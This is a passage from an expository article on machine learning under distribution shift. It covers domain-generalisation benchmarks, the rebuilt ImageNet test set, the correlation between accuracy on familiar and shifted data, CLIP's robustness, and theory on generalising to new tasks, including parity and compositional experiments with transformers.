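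Carefully tuned pooled training matched or beat the special methods on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that the results depended heavily on how they chose each model's settings. They compared validating on held-back examples from the training domains, on a whole training domain left out in turn, and on examples from the test domain. Validating on examples from the training domains can favour the wrong settings. In the original ColoredMNIST, for example, a model that relies on colour gets a higher validation score than one that relies on shape. Validating on the test domain avoids this, but it uses labels that a developer would not have for a new domain.

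The scores on PACS, one of the seven datasets, show how little we can conclude from four domains. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reproduces these accuracies from earlier work. Each column is for a different held-out domain. The CORAL method makes the averages and correlations of the network's internal features similar across domains.

| Method | Art | Cartoons | Photos | Sketches | Average |
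|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 84.7% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| Group DRO | 83.5% | 79.1% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| IRM | 84.8% | 76.4% | 96.7% | 76.1% | 83.5% |
| CORAL | 88.3% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 78.8% | 86.2% |

Pooled training's accuracy varies by 18 points between domains, while the averages of the four methods differ by less than 3 points. CORAL's lead over pooled training comes almost entirely from the art images. The lead averages 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1 point across the four domains, so it is weak evidence that CORAL would do better on a fifth domain.

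Later runs have even reversed the order. On Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photos from four camera locations, CORAL had earlier scored 47.6% and pooled training 46.1%. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports new runs in which pooled training reached 49.0% and CORAL 41.6%. Pooled training did better at all four locations, by 5 to 12 points. Such a large change between runs of the same methods suggests that implementation details can matter more than the choice of method.

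*ERM++* (2023) improved pooled training by using the training data better, starting from a better network and regularising more strongly. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a later version of that work claimed to outperform all recent special methods on DomainBed. Other researchers still report improvements over pooled training. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) ranks its method first or second on the real-image datasets, but its main comparison selects models using data from the test domain.

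So DomainBed gives no good evidence that any special method reliably beats well-tuned pooled training. The benchmark is also dated. Many current models first train on huge collections of web images, which include plenty of sketches and cartoons, so the benchmark's held-out domains may no longer be new to them.

### Choosing the domains and the objective

A developer with a fixed labelling budget should usually spread it over more domains. In the hospital example, 1,000 patients from each of six hospitals gave a standard error of 3.3 points. Taking 100 patients from each of 60 hospitals keeps the total at 6,000 but lowers the standard error to 1.1. But with only 100 patients, the accuracy estimate for any one hospital has a standard error of about 4 points, which is too imprecise to tell whether a borderline hospital passes. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026)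 derives a sample requirement for each domain that depends on the number of domains, but includes no experiments to check it.

Training on hospitals that differ in equipment, patients and record-keeping helps because fewer misleading features will look reliable at all of them. The hospitals used for testing should instead be a random sample of those where the model will be used, because the average over a deliberately varied set describes only that set.

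Developers must hold out whole domains. If patients from one hospital appear in both the training and the test data, the test measures performance on new patients at a hospital already used in training. Developers also need separate held-out domains for choosing settings and for the final test. With only six hospitals, they can leave out each in turn to compare settings, but should then test the model at a seventh before claiming that it works elsewhere.

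The choice of training objective depends on who is harmed when the model fails. Pooled training suits a company that cares about its total number of mistakes, as long as it weights the domains by how often it expects to encounter them. Group DRO is better if the model must meet a minimum standard at every hospital, though a domain with very noisy labels can dominate training. IRM is worth trying and comparing against pooled training when there are many domains and developers suspect that a few features are misleading.

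All three objectives produce a single rule for all domains, which is a mistake if the same input has different correct labels in different domains. For example, two hospitals might use different thresholds for diagnosing the same disease. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* shows that pooled training is then provably suboptimal and that a model given information about the domain can do strictly better. A developer training on data from both hospitals should record each hospital's threshold and give it to the model as an input.

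## Predicting accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on familiar data

A developer who has no labelled data from a new domain can measure a model's accuracy only on familiar data. In principle, that figure might not predict accuracy on the new domain at all. The cat rule and the XOR rule are both perfect on the training photos, but one of them fails completely once the pixel turns yellow. Trained networks tend to differ from each other less than those two rules, and researchers have measured how closely their accuracy on shifted data is related to their accuracy on familiar data.

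### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had spent seven years comparing image classifiers on the same 50,000 ImageNet photos. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set to see whether the scores would hold on fresh photos collected in the same way.

The researchers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded in the same period as the originals. Paid workers saw a category's description beside a grid of candidate photos and picked the photos that matched it. The share of workers who pick a photo is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy the photo is to recognise. Workers also judged some of the original photos, so the researchers could choose new ones with similar selection frequencies, ten for each of the 1,000 categories.

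Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet photos, and by 3 to 15 points on a new test set for CIFAR-10. Sampling error can't explain this, since the standard error of an accuracy near 65% on 10,000 photos is about half a point. Overfitting to the old test set is also unlikely, because it should have made the newest, most heavily tuned models lose the most. Instead, each additional point of accuracy on the old photos came with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet photos and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

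Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder. Accuracy depended heavily on which photos they chose. When they took only photos with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, accuracy was on average about 3 points lower than on the original test set. When they took the most often selected photos in each category, it was about 2 points higher.

In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the original drop to noise in the selection frequencies. Only a handful of workers judged each photo, so a photo with a true frequency of 0.6 could measure 0.7 by luck. This happened more often with the new candidates, because an unfiltered Flickr search returns more doubtful photos than a finished dataset contains. Matching the measured frequencies therefore left the new photos harder than the old ones. After the researchers corrected for this, about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an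 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A subtle bias in one filtering step had changed P, even though a careful team was trying to draw from the same distribution again.

### The line and a possible reason for it

Models often keep their accuracy ranking when the data shifts. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques meant to make models robust gave no benefit on natural shifts beyond what the models' ordinary accuracy predicted. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported strong correlations between accuracy on familiar and shifted data beyond ImageNet, including on variants of CIFAR-10, satellite images, wildlife photos from new cameras and a synthetic task of judging an object's pose. The correlations held across network designs, training settings, training times and amounts of training data.

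Training a network on more data from P usually improves its accuracy under Q as well, but the two accuracies still fall on the same line as those of the other networks, so the gap between them is still the one expected at that point on the line.

The points fit a straight line best after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve with that fraction of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

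Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which such a line appears. Suppose two classes have normally distributed inputs, centred on μ and −μ, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ and no offset is right with probability

Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply μ by α and the noise by γ. The expression in brackets is multiplied by α/γ, whatever θ is, so

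probit(accuracy under Q) = (α/γ) × probit(accuracy under P)

With α = 0.8 and γ = 1.25, the slope is 0.64. A classifier that is 97.7% accurate under P is then 90% accurate under Q, and one that is 84% accurate under P falls to 74%.

If the noise grows in some directions and not in others, the slope depends on θ. Two classifiers with equal accuracy under P can then have different accuracies under Q, and the points scatter. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations on some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The model is only a candidate explanation, since deep networks aren't linear and photos aren't normally distributed.

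### Making a forecast, with and without labels

To use the relation, a developer scores several existing models on both familiar and shifted data, converts the accuracies to probits and fits a line. Suppose the line is

probit(accuracy under Q) = 0.8 × probit(accuracy under P) − 0.3

On this line, 80% accuracy under P corresponds to 65% under Q, and 90% corresponds to 77%. A new model with 95% accuracy under P has a probit of 1.645. The line maps this to a probit of 1.016 under Q, which is a predicted accuracy of 84.5%.

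The forecast is more reliable the closer the known models lie to the line. If they typically miss it by one point, a similar new model should land within about two points of its forecast. That is accurate enough to predict a large drop, but often not to choose between two good models. If one is forecast to score 0.6 points higher than the other, and each independently misses the line by about one point, it will actually score higher only about two times in three. Even when the correlation is close to 1 across models ranging from poor to excellent, many pairs of top models can rank in the opposite order from their forecasts.

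Fitting the line also takes labelled data from Q, and anyone who has those labels would do better to test the new model on them directly. The forecast is useful mainly when somebody else holds the data, or when developers want to choose among many versions without repeatedly using their only shifted test set. The line is also a baseline for judging methods. Researchers say a model has effective robustness if its accuracy under Q is higher than the line predicts from its accuracy under P.

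Agreement between models can replace labels in predicting accuracy on shifted data. Earlier work found that the disagreement between two networks trained with different random seeds closely tracks their error on familiar data, provided that the networks are well calibrated as a group. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extended this idea to shifted data. For each pair of networks, it compared how often they gave the same answer on familiar inputs and on shifted inputs. When the networks' accuracies on the two kinds of data lay on a line, these agreement rates did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

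For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 85% of familiar images and 70.2% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 92% and 79.5%. In probits, the line through those two points has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. For a network that is 95% accurate on familiar data, this line again gives a predicted accuracy of 84.5% on new data, this time without using any labels from the new source. In practice, a developer would use many more than two pairs.

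The match between the two lines has been observed in neural networks but not in other kinds of classifier. Like the D3M monitor, the method can fail when the networks agree but are all wrong, either because the labelling rule has changed or because they have learned the same shortcut.

### When higher familiar accuracy means lower accuracy elsewhere

ColoredMNIST shows how the relation can reverse. In the pooled training data, a digit's colour matches the label 85% of the time and its shape 75%. Suppose a model follows colour on a random share s of the images and shape on the rest. Its accuracy is 75 + 10s percent on familiar data and 75 − 65s percent in the test domain, where colour matches the label only 10% of the time. A model that always uses shape gets 75% in both places. One that uses colour half the time gets 80% on familiar data and 42.5% in the test domain, and one that always uses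 colour gets 85% and 10%. The two accuracies are still linearly related, but accuracy on the shifted data falls by 6.5 points for each point gained on familiar data.

If colour instead matched the label 80% of the time in the new domain, accuracy there would be 75 + 5s percent and the line would slope upwards, even though the models relied on colour just as much as before. The line slopes downwards only when the shortcut is less reliable in the new domain than the feature it replaced.

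Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2025 to popular benchmarks for distribution shift. They derived conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a misleading feature, or shortcut, and showed that the usual upward line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the benchmarks they examined still had the line. They argued that such benchmarks are misspecified for testing whether a model avoids shortcuts, because the shift doesn't make the shortcuts harmful. This may also partly explain why pooled training does so well on them compared with special methods for several domains. The benchmarks can still be good samples of the shifts that users meet, in which case the forecast from the line is useful, but they are poor evidence about a shift that breaks a shortcut.

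Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can also have higher average accuracy on a shifted test set, yet do worse on part of it. In a second study that year, Salaudeen and another group searched several benchmarks for subsets of images where this happens. They found coherent subsets, some containing more than half of the shifted images. A developer who repeats such a search should check the pattern on models left out of it, since a large enough search will find a few such subsets by luck.

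Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy training labels and nuisance features (features with no bearing on the correct label) can together also be enough to make the correlation negative. A network can fit a wrong label by attaching weight to irrelevant details of that one example. This causes few mistakes under P, where those details are rare or faint, but the same weights cause more mistakes when a shift makes the details prominent.

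Suppose that longer training helps a network learn the real pattern, which raises accuracy by two points under both P and Q, but also makes it memorise more wrong labels, which lowers accuracy by half a point under P and ten points under Q. Its accuracy then rises by 1.5 points on familiar data and falls by 8 on shifted data. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the shifted error of linear classifiers, which is large under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features. They add that shortcut features worsen the problem, because a model that relies on them doesn't use the more complex real signal.

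In 2022, Damien Teney and colleagues reported that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data were inversely correlated in several real datasets. They argued that earlier studies could have missed this pattern by testing a narrow selection of models. Networks trained with the same objective tend to learn the same features in different amounts, so a line fitted to their accuracies is a poor guide to how a network that uses other features will perform. The models used for a forecast should therefore include some trained in unusual ways, as well as the kind to be released.

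### Whether scale removes the problem

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is the best-known exception to the line. It learned to match images with their captions from 400 million pairs collected on the web. To classify a photo, CLIP compares it with a short text for each category, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labelled photos. The largest version matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, but lost far less accuracy on shifted data.

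| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Objects in unusual positions and places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

Using models like ResNet-101 to predict CLIP's accuracy on renditions would have produced an error of about 50 points. OpenAI's researchers also fitted a new classifier to CLIP's internal features, using ImageNet's labelled photos. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, so the gain came from something specific to ImageNet.

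CLIP was trained on more data than earlier networks, and more varied data, with captions instead of category labels and a different objective. In 2022, Alex Fang, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues tested which of these differences made it more robust. They recovered the original Flickr captions for about 464,000 ImageNet photos and trained CLIP-style models on them. These models were no more robust than models trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. On a broader collection of web photos, models trained without captions were about as robust as models trained with them. The team concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the variety of its training data, and that the amount of data, the captions and the objective contributed little or nothing.

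That finding has two possible explanations. A network trained on varied data might learn features that work in domains it has never seen, or the web might contain enough sketches and cartoons that the test images were already familiar to CLIP. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran two experiments to find out which, using LAION, a public collection of captioned web images.

In the first paper, published in 2024, they removed the web images most similar to the test images, until the closest remaining matches were no closer than those in ImageNet's own training set. They then retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images could not fully explain CLIP's accuracy. They also found a subset of 100 million images, a quarter of the original collection, that produced the same accuracy on the shifted test sets as the full collection.

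Removing the closest match to each test sketch still leaves many other sketches in the training data. In the second experiment, published in 2025, the researchers therefore separated the training images by style, building one set of about 57 million natural photos and another of about 16 million renditions. They then tested CLIP models trained on each set. A large part of CLIP's success on renditions depended on having renditions in the training data. The researchers say that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

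"Illusion" is a little harsh, because the sketches that CLIP classifies correctly are mostly new to it, and it is still a good sketch classifier for anyone who needs one. But the experiments weaken the claim that scale alone solves distribution shift. A larger web collection helps with sketches by moving them from Q into P. It helps much less with images that are rare on the web, such as those from a new kind of microscope.

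### Shape, texture and a different kind of vision

The line describes networks that resemble each other. People can be as accurate as a network on ordinary photos but differ sharply from it on altered ones, because they rely on different features. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) found that networks and people both recognised almost all of the objects in ordinary photos, but that the networks did far worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on bare outlines.

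Silhouettes are themselves a large shift for a network trained on photos, so that result alone does not show what the network had been using. The researchers therefore made images in which the two cues conflicted, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either cue, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with between 17% and 43% for three well-known networks.

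Those networks are long out of date, but a weaker form of the difference persists. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published in *iScience* a comparison of people with more than 200 networks. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Menschen sind noch deutlich besser in Bilderkennung als KI-Programme* (2026), they altered 240 images to produce silhouettes, patches of texture without an outline, and pictures tiled with many small objects, which keep the inner detail but destroy the overall shape. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and people did better whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

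In a follow-up, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail". Those are all ImageNet categories, and a classifier limited to a fixed list can't answer "a cat made of crosses". But "cat" was normally on the list too, and the local pattern outweighed the outline. According to the news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, models trained on images together with text generally had a more human-like pattern of accuracy, but lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be judged by itself.

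Like pictures of animals made of crosses, photos taken in fog, at dusk or with the subject partly hidden lose fine detail but keep the outline. In these conditions, a network's accuracy on clear photos may be a poor guide to how it compares with a human driver or ranger.

### Transfer failures in biology

Biologists often download a published model and apply it at a site its developers never saw. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a Perspective in *PLOS Biology*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that published accuracy figures mislead these users. Their clearest example is a network from a 2020 study by Michael Tabak and colleagues, trained on over 3 million camera-trap images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate within its training domain, but its accuracy was as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region.

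This is a more serious failure than the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet, and it happened despite varied training data. It is also the worst of several results, so it shows how bad transfer can get, not how bad it is on average. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray present no new data, and their suggestion that most, if not all, current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside narrow settings goes beyond their examples. Wildlife photos are one of the cases in which Miller and colleagues found a strong correlation, so a biologist choosing between two camera-trap models has some reason to prefer the one with the higher published accuracy, but very little reason to expect that accuracy at a new site.

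Some of the other examples concern a mismatch between a model's score and its purpose. Among models that track the posture of birds in a flock, those with the best computer-vision scores did not give the most accurate results when researchers checked them by hand. This can happen without any distribution shift if the score depends on precision that the biologist does not need.

They recommend that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which they expect a model to work. They also want journals to ask for preview tools, web pages where users can run a model on their own labelled images before adopting it. Testing a model this way need not take much work, because 100 images can be enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy. If a model advertised as 97% accurate gets 36 out of 100 local images right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy there is about 27% to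 46%. The images do have to be randomly selected from the site, across different days and cameras.

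## Why more possible tasks make generalisation harder, and when they do not

A camera-trap model does the same task at every site, though it may do it badly at some. Many models now also have to do tasks they were never trained on. A task is a rule that assigns an output to each input. Even ten yes-or-no features can take 1,024 combinations of values, and a rule can give each combination either of two labels, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

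### Average success, success on every task and success on new tasks

The number of possible tasks doesn't matter for estimating a finished model's average success rate. Suppose we draw 1,000 tasks at random and record whether the model passes each one. The 95% margin of error for the pass rate is at most 3.1 percentage points, whether the collection holds a hundred thousand tasks or a hundred billion. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise in a large country as in a small one. This holds only if the draws are i.i.d. from a collection that stays the same.

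Passing every task does get harder as the collection grows. If a model fails each task with probability 0.1% and the failures are independent, it passes all N tasks with probability 0.999^N. That is 37% for 1,000 tasks and under 0.01% for 10,000. A 99% chance of passing all 10,000 requires a failure rate of about one in a million per task. Passing every task can be much easier if the failures are dependent. If all the failures had a single cause that occurred 0.1% of the time, the model would pass everything 99.9% of the time, however many tasks there were.

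Developers may also want a model to do tasks that were not in its training data, and a large number of possible tasks can bring its overall accuracy close to chance. Suppose there are 100,000 unrelated tasks, each with one yes-or-no answer, and a model has learned 1,000 of them. It gets those right and guesses the other 99,000, so its overall accuracy is 50.5%. With a million tasks, it would be 50.05%. This is the no-free-lunch result with tasks in place of inputs.

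Real tasks are usually related, which can make a new one much easier to identify. If a learner already has a list of the rules that a new task might follow, each yes-or-no demonstration can at best halve the list. In principle, 17 demonstrations can single out one rule from 100,000, and 20 can single out one from a million. Having many possible tasks therefore adds little difficulty once the learner knows what they have in common. The hard part is learning this shared structure from a limited number of training tasks.

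### Learning what related tasks have in common

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) treats tasks as i.i.d. draws from a distribution, which it calls an environment. The learner receives m examples of each of n tasks. It looks for a hypothesis class that contains a good rule for each task, rather than one rule that works on all of them. When a new task arrives, it searches only that class. The learner therefore gets its inductive bias from data instead of from its designer.

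For example, a neural network might compute k features of its input that all tasks share, using W weights, while each task combines the features in its own way. Baxter proved that the number of examples needed per task is then at most of order

k + W/n

Multiplying by n gives nk + W examples in total. The tasks share the W examples needed to learn the features, and each task needs k more to learn its own combination of them. Ignoring constants, with W = 10,000 and k = 10, a single task needs 10,010 examples. If 100 tasks share the features, each needs 110, and if 10,000 tasks share them, each needs 11. Once the features are known, a new task needs only about 10 examples.

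For the features to work on new tasks, the learner also needs on the order of W/ε² training tasks, where ε is the margin in the average loss. This bound does not depend on the number of possible tasks, which may be infinite. But it is very loose. With W = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound requires at least a million training tasks. In an earlier experiment that Baxter describes, a measure of similarity trained on only 400 Japanese characters worked for learning 2,600 others.

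The guarantee covers an average over tasks, and Baxter notes that it does not rule out very bad results on some of them. If the best rule in the learned class for each task has an error of 2% on average across tasks, that error could still be 10% or more on up to a fifth of them. The guarantee also applies only if the new tasks come from the same environment as the training tasks.

### What training tasks cannot supply

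Baxter's result says how much data is enough. Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning*, asked how much is necessary. Meta-learning means using data from many tasks to learn a new one faster. They considered J tasks with clearly different correct parameters. The learner gets n examples of each of M training tasks and k demonstrations of a new one. For any algorithm, they proved that

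worst-case loss ≥ L × [1 − (1 + (Mn/(J − 1) + k)α) / log₂ J]

Here L is the loss from missing the correct parameters by half the smallest distance between two tasks, and α is an upper limit, in bits, on how much one example can help to tell two tasks apart.

The formula divides the Mn training examples by J − 1 but does not divide the k demonstrations, so with 1,024 tasks, a training example counts for about a thousandth of a demonstration. If α is 0.1 bits and the learner has 20 demonstrations but no training data, the loss is at least 0.7L. Adding 10,000 training examples lowers this limit only to 0.6L, as would adding ten demonstrations.

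Even unlimited data from the training tasks may not help much. If the learner has mastered 512 of the 1,024 tasks and the new task is not one of them, 512 candidates remain. The learner has gained one of the ten bits needed to identify the new task, and a second bound from Lucas and colleagues gives a loss of at least 0.6L. Demonstrations of the new task can remove this obstacle. The bound reaches zero at 80 demonstrations, or at 180 if there are about a million tasks and the learner has mastered half of them. Squaring the number of tasks therefore roughly doubles the number of demonstrations at which the bound reaches zero.

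These bounds describe a worst case in which the known tasks provide almost no information about how to build the unknown ones. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of how tasks are related is weak, so the bounds may be too pessimistic. In Baxter's network, by contrast, the learner reuses features it has already found when it learns a new task. Lucas and colleagues also analysed a linear model in which every task's parameters lie near a common centre. In that model, extra training tasks helped most when the new task's data were noisy compared with the differences between tasks.

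### When a transformer goes beyond its training tasks

Neither theory predicts what a standard network will learn from a limited set of tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

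Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. The correct output was the sum of eight inputs, each multiplied by the matching number on the list, plus some noise. The model saw up to 16 examples in a prompt and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers varied the number of different lists used in training and tested the model on new lists.

They compared the transformer with two methods. The first, which is the best possible on the training tasks, knows all of those tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt better. The second is ridge regression, which assumes only that the hidden numbers come from a normal distribution and is the best possible on new tasks from that distribution.

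With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the method that knows the training tasks, doing very well on those and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. More examples of the same tasks generally tied the model more closely to those tasks and made it worse on new ones, until the number of training tasks passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more examples made it better on new tasks.

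This is surprising because the method that is given the training tasks always has the lower training loss. The transformer did well on new tasks because it did not fully minimise the loss it was trained on. The reason may partly be that it could not store so many tasks precisely, since a smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. But this does not seem to explain all of it, because the transformer still did better on new tasks when the researchers blurred the other method's information about the training tasks by the best possible amount.

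The threshold grew slowly with the complexity of the tasks, from roughly 16,000 tasks with eight hidden numbers to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. If the model had needed a training task close to every possible one, the threshold would have grown exponentially. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10^8 possible lists of eight numbers and 10^32 possible lists of 32.

Raventós and colleagues call the new tasks "fundamentally new", which is too strong. The training tasks and the new tasks came from the same normal distribution, so the new tasks were unseen but still in-distribution. The experiment shows that a transformer can generalise from a sample of tasks to the population they came from, with far fewer tasks than full coverage would require. It is unclear how to apply the threshold to language, as the researchers acknowledge, because there is no agreed way to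 count the tasks in a large collection of text.

### How difficulty grows with the number of dimensions

The exponential growth that the transformer avoided is what a learner faces if it has no useful inductive bias. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, proposed a way to measure how much bias a task requires. Take a very large set of possible rules, all equally likely, and keep those that fit the training data. The difficulty is then

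−log₂(share of these rules whose error on new data is below a target)

If one in 1,024 of the rules that fit the training data also does well on new data, the difficulty is 10 bits. The learner has to get those 10 bits from something other than the training data, such as the design of the network.

A simple grid shows why this measure grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose each dimension of the input has ten distinguishable values and every cell has its own yes-or-no label. Three dimensions give 1,000 cells. After 500 examples from different cells, 500 labels are still unknown, so getting them all right takes 500 more bits. Six dimensions give a million cells, and the same 500 examples leave 999,500 bits still needed. Finer detail adds far fewer cells than extra dimensions do. Doubling the number of values per dimension in the three-dimensional grid gives only 8,000 cells.

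Boopathy and colleagues used smooth functions instead of a grid, but their estimate grows in the same way. They estimated about 10^41 bits for the ImageNet classification task and about 10^145 bits for a test with handwritten characters, although the characters are much simpler than photos. In that test, the learner gets one example of each of 20 characters and must classify new images of them. It therefore has to respond correctly to every possible set of 20 examples as well as to every possible new image, which adds many more dimensions.

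These numbers are useful for ranking tasks but not for estimating what a practical learner needs. A network specified by 16 billion bits can classify ImageNet photos well. The figure of 10^41 is much larger because the calculation starts by treating every rule in a vast set as equally likely. On the same scale, a modern vision transformer supplies only 19% more information about ImageNet than a simple linear classifier. Boopathy and colleagues say that they did not design the measure to be quantitatively precise, and that its values far exceed practical model sizes.

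The exponential growth applies to a learner that assumes only smoothness, but it can disappear if the learner can build the rule from a small number of reusable parts.

### Tasks built from a few kinds of step

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, studied tasks that consist of T steps in a fixed order, with D possible operations at each step. Choosing one operation for every step gives D^T tasks. They proved that a learner can handle all of these after training on only

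D ln(100DT)

tasks, drawn uniformly at random. The probability of failure on a new task is at most 2%.

| Choices per step (D) | Steps (T) | Possible tasks | Training tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100,000 | 86 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 93 |
| 10 | 20 | 10^20 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 billion | 1,082 |

The second and fourth rows have the same number of possible tasks, but the fourth needs nearly 12 times as many training tasks. How many are needed depends mainly on the number of choices at each step.

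This is because the training tasks only have to include each operation at least once at each step, not every combination of operations. With D = 10 and T = 5, there are 50 pairs of a step and an operation. A random task has a one in ten chance of using a given operation at a given step, so 86 tasks all miss it with probability 0.9^86, or about 0.01%. By the union bound, the probability that any of the 50 pairs is missing is at most 0.6%.

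The learner uses the demonstrations to identify a new task's operations one at a time. It picks the first operation from ten candidates, then the second from ten, and so on, without having to compare all 100,000 tasks.

The theorem requires several conditions, and some of them are demanding.

- **Identifiable steps.** The demonstrations must show the output of every step, and different operations must produce measurably different outputs. Let c be the smallest difference, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The learner needs 2 ln(100Tn)/c² demonstrations of the new task, where n is the number of training tasks. In the example, that is 86 if c is 0.5 but about 2,130 if c is 0.1.
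- **Unlimited data for each training task.** The main theorem lets the number of examples per task go to infinity. An appendix gives a finite version under the further assumption that every wrong hypothesis also differs from the truth by a fixed margin. With 1,000 hypotheses per step and a margin of 0.5, about 141 examples per task are enough in this example to keep the probability of a mistake in training below 1%.
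- **Random training tasks.** Every operation must be equally common at every step. If one operation occurred in only one task in 1,000, the learner would need about 3,000 training tasks, by the 3/n rule.

The proof also constructs a learning algorithm with this task structure built in, so it does not show that a neural network would learn the structure on its own.

### Testing the theory on parity

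Abedsoltan and colleagues trained transformers on parity tasks. Each input is a string of bits, and each task has a secret set of positions. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. With ten bits and two secret positions, there are 45 tasks. They trained a model on some of these tasks and tested it on others, giving it worked examples of the new task in the prompt.

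When the examples showed only the final answer, accuracy on new tasks was only slightly better than chance, no matter how many training tasks the researchers used. When the examples also showed the intermediate steps, accuracy rose to nearly 100% as the number of training tasks grew. In these steps, the model wrote the bit at one secret position, then combined it with the bit at the next.

The theory's explanation is that without the steps, each task is a single operation chosen from 45, and knowing some of these operations does not reveal the others. With the steps, there are only ten choices at a time. But as the number of training tasks grew, models trained without the steps also performed poorly on new inputs for those same tasks. They therefore failed partly because they had not learned parity at all, and not only because they could not generalise to new tasks.

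With 15 bits, about 122 training tasks were enough for over 95% accuracy on new tasks, whether there were three secret positions (455 possible tasks) or seven (6,435 possible tasks). The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the secret positions from the network's internal activity, and it was right at least 91% of the time at each step, which is good evidence that the network was identifying the operations one by one.

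The choice of training tasks mattered more than their number. The researchers used ten bits and three secret positions, listed in increasing order, which gives 120 possible tasks. In one experiment, they removed the 20 tasks whose second secret position was 5 and trained on the rest. Accuracy on the removed tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing. In another experiment, they removed the eight tasks whose secret positions included both 4 and 6, and accuracy on those tasks was 96.2%.

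The theorem's coverage condition predicts this difference. Without the eight tasks, the training data still included 4 and 6 at every step where they could occur, just never together. Without the 20 tasks, it never included 5 at the second step, and the model did not generalise to that step from examples of 5 at the first and third. More examples of the 100 remaining tasks would still not have included 5 at the second step, just as more photos with red pixels would not have ruled out the XOR rule.

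Abedsoltan and colleagues found similar results for arithmetic, where training on a few hundred tasks was enough to generalise to more than 33 million. But when models translated a word through a chain of languages, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, whereas the theorem predicts that it grows with the logarithm of the length. They suggest that errors accumulate along the chain. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps correctly only about 90% of the time.

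### Combining more realistic skills

In parity tasks, the answer format specifies which kind of operation the model should do next. Most problems do not include such a plan. Several recent experiments tested whether language models can combine skills without one, usually after reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for correct answers.

*OMEGA* (2025) gives the clearest negative result. It used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills, leaving out every problem that needed both. The model often scored above 69% on each skill separately, but in almost all cases it failed on problems that required the two together. So training on every component skill is not always enough, because the model may also have to work out how to combine them.

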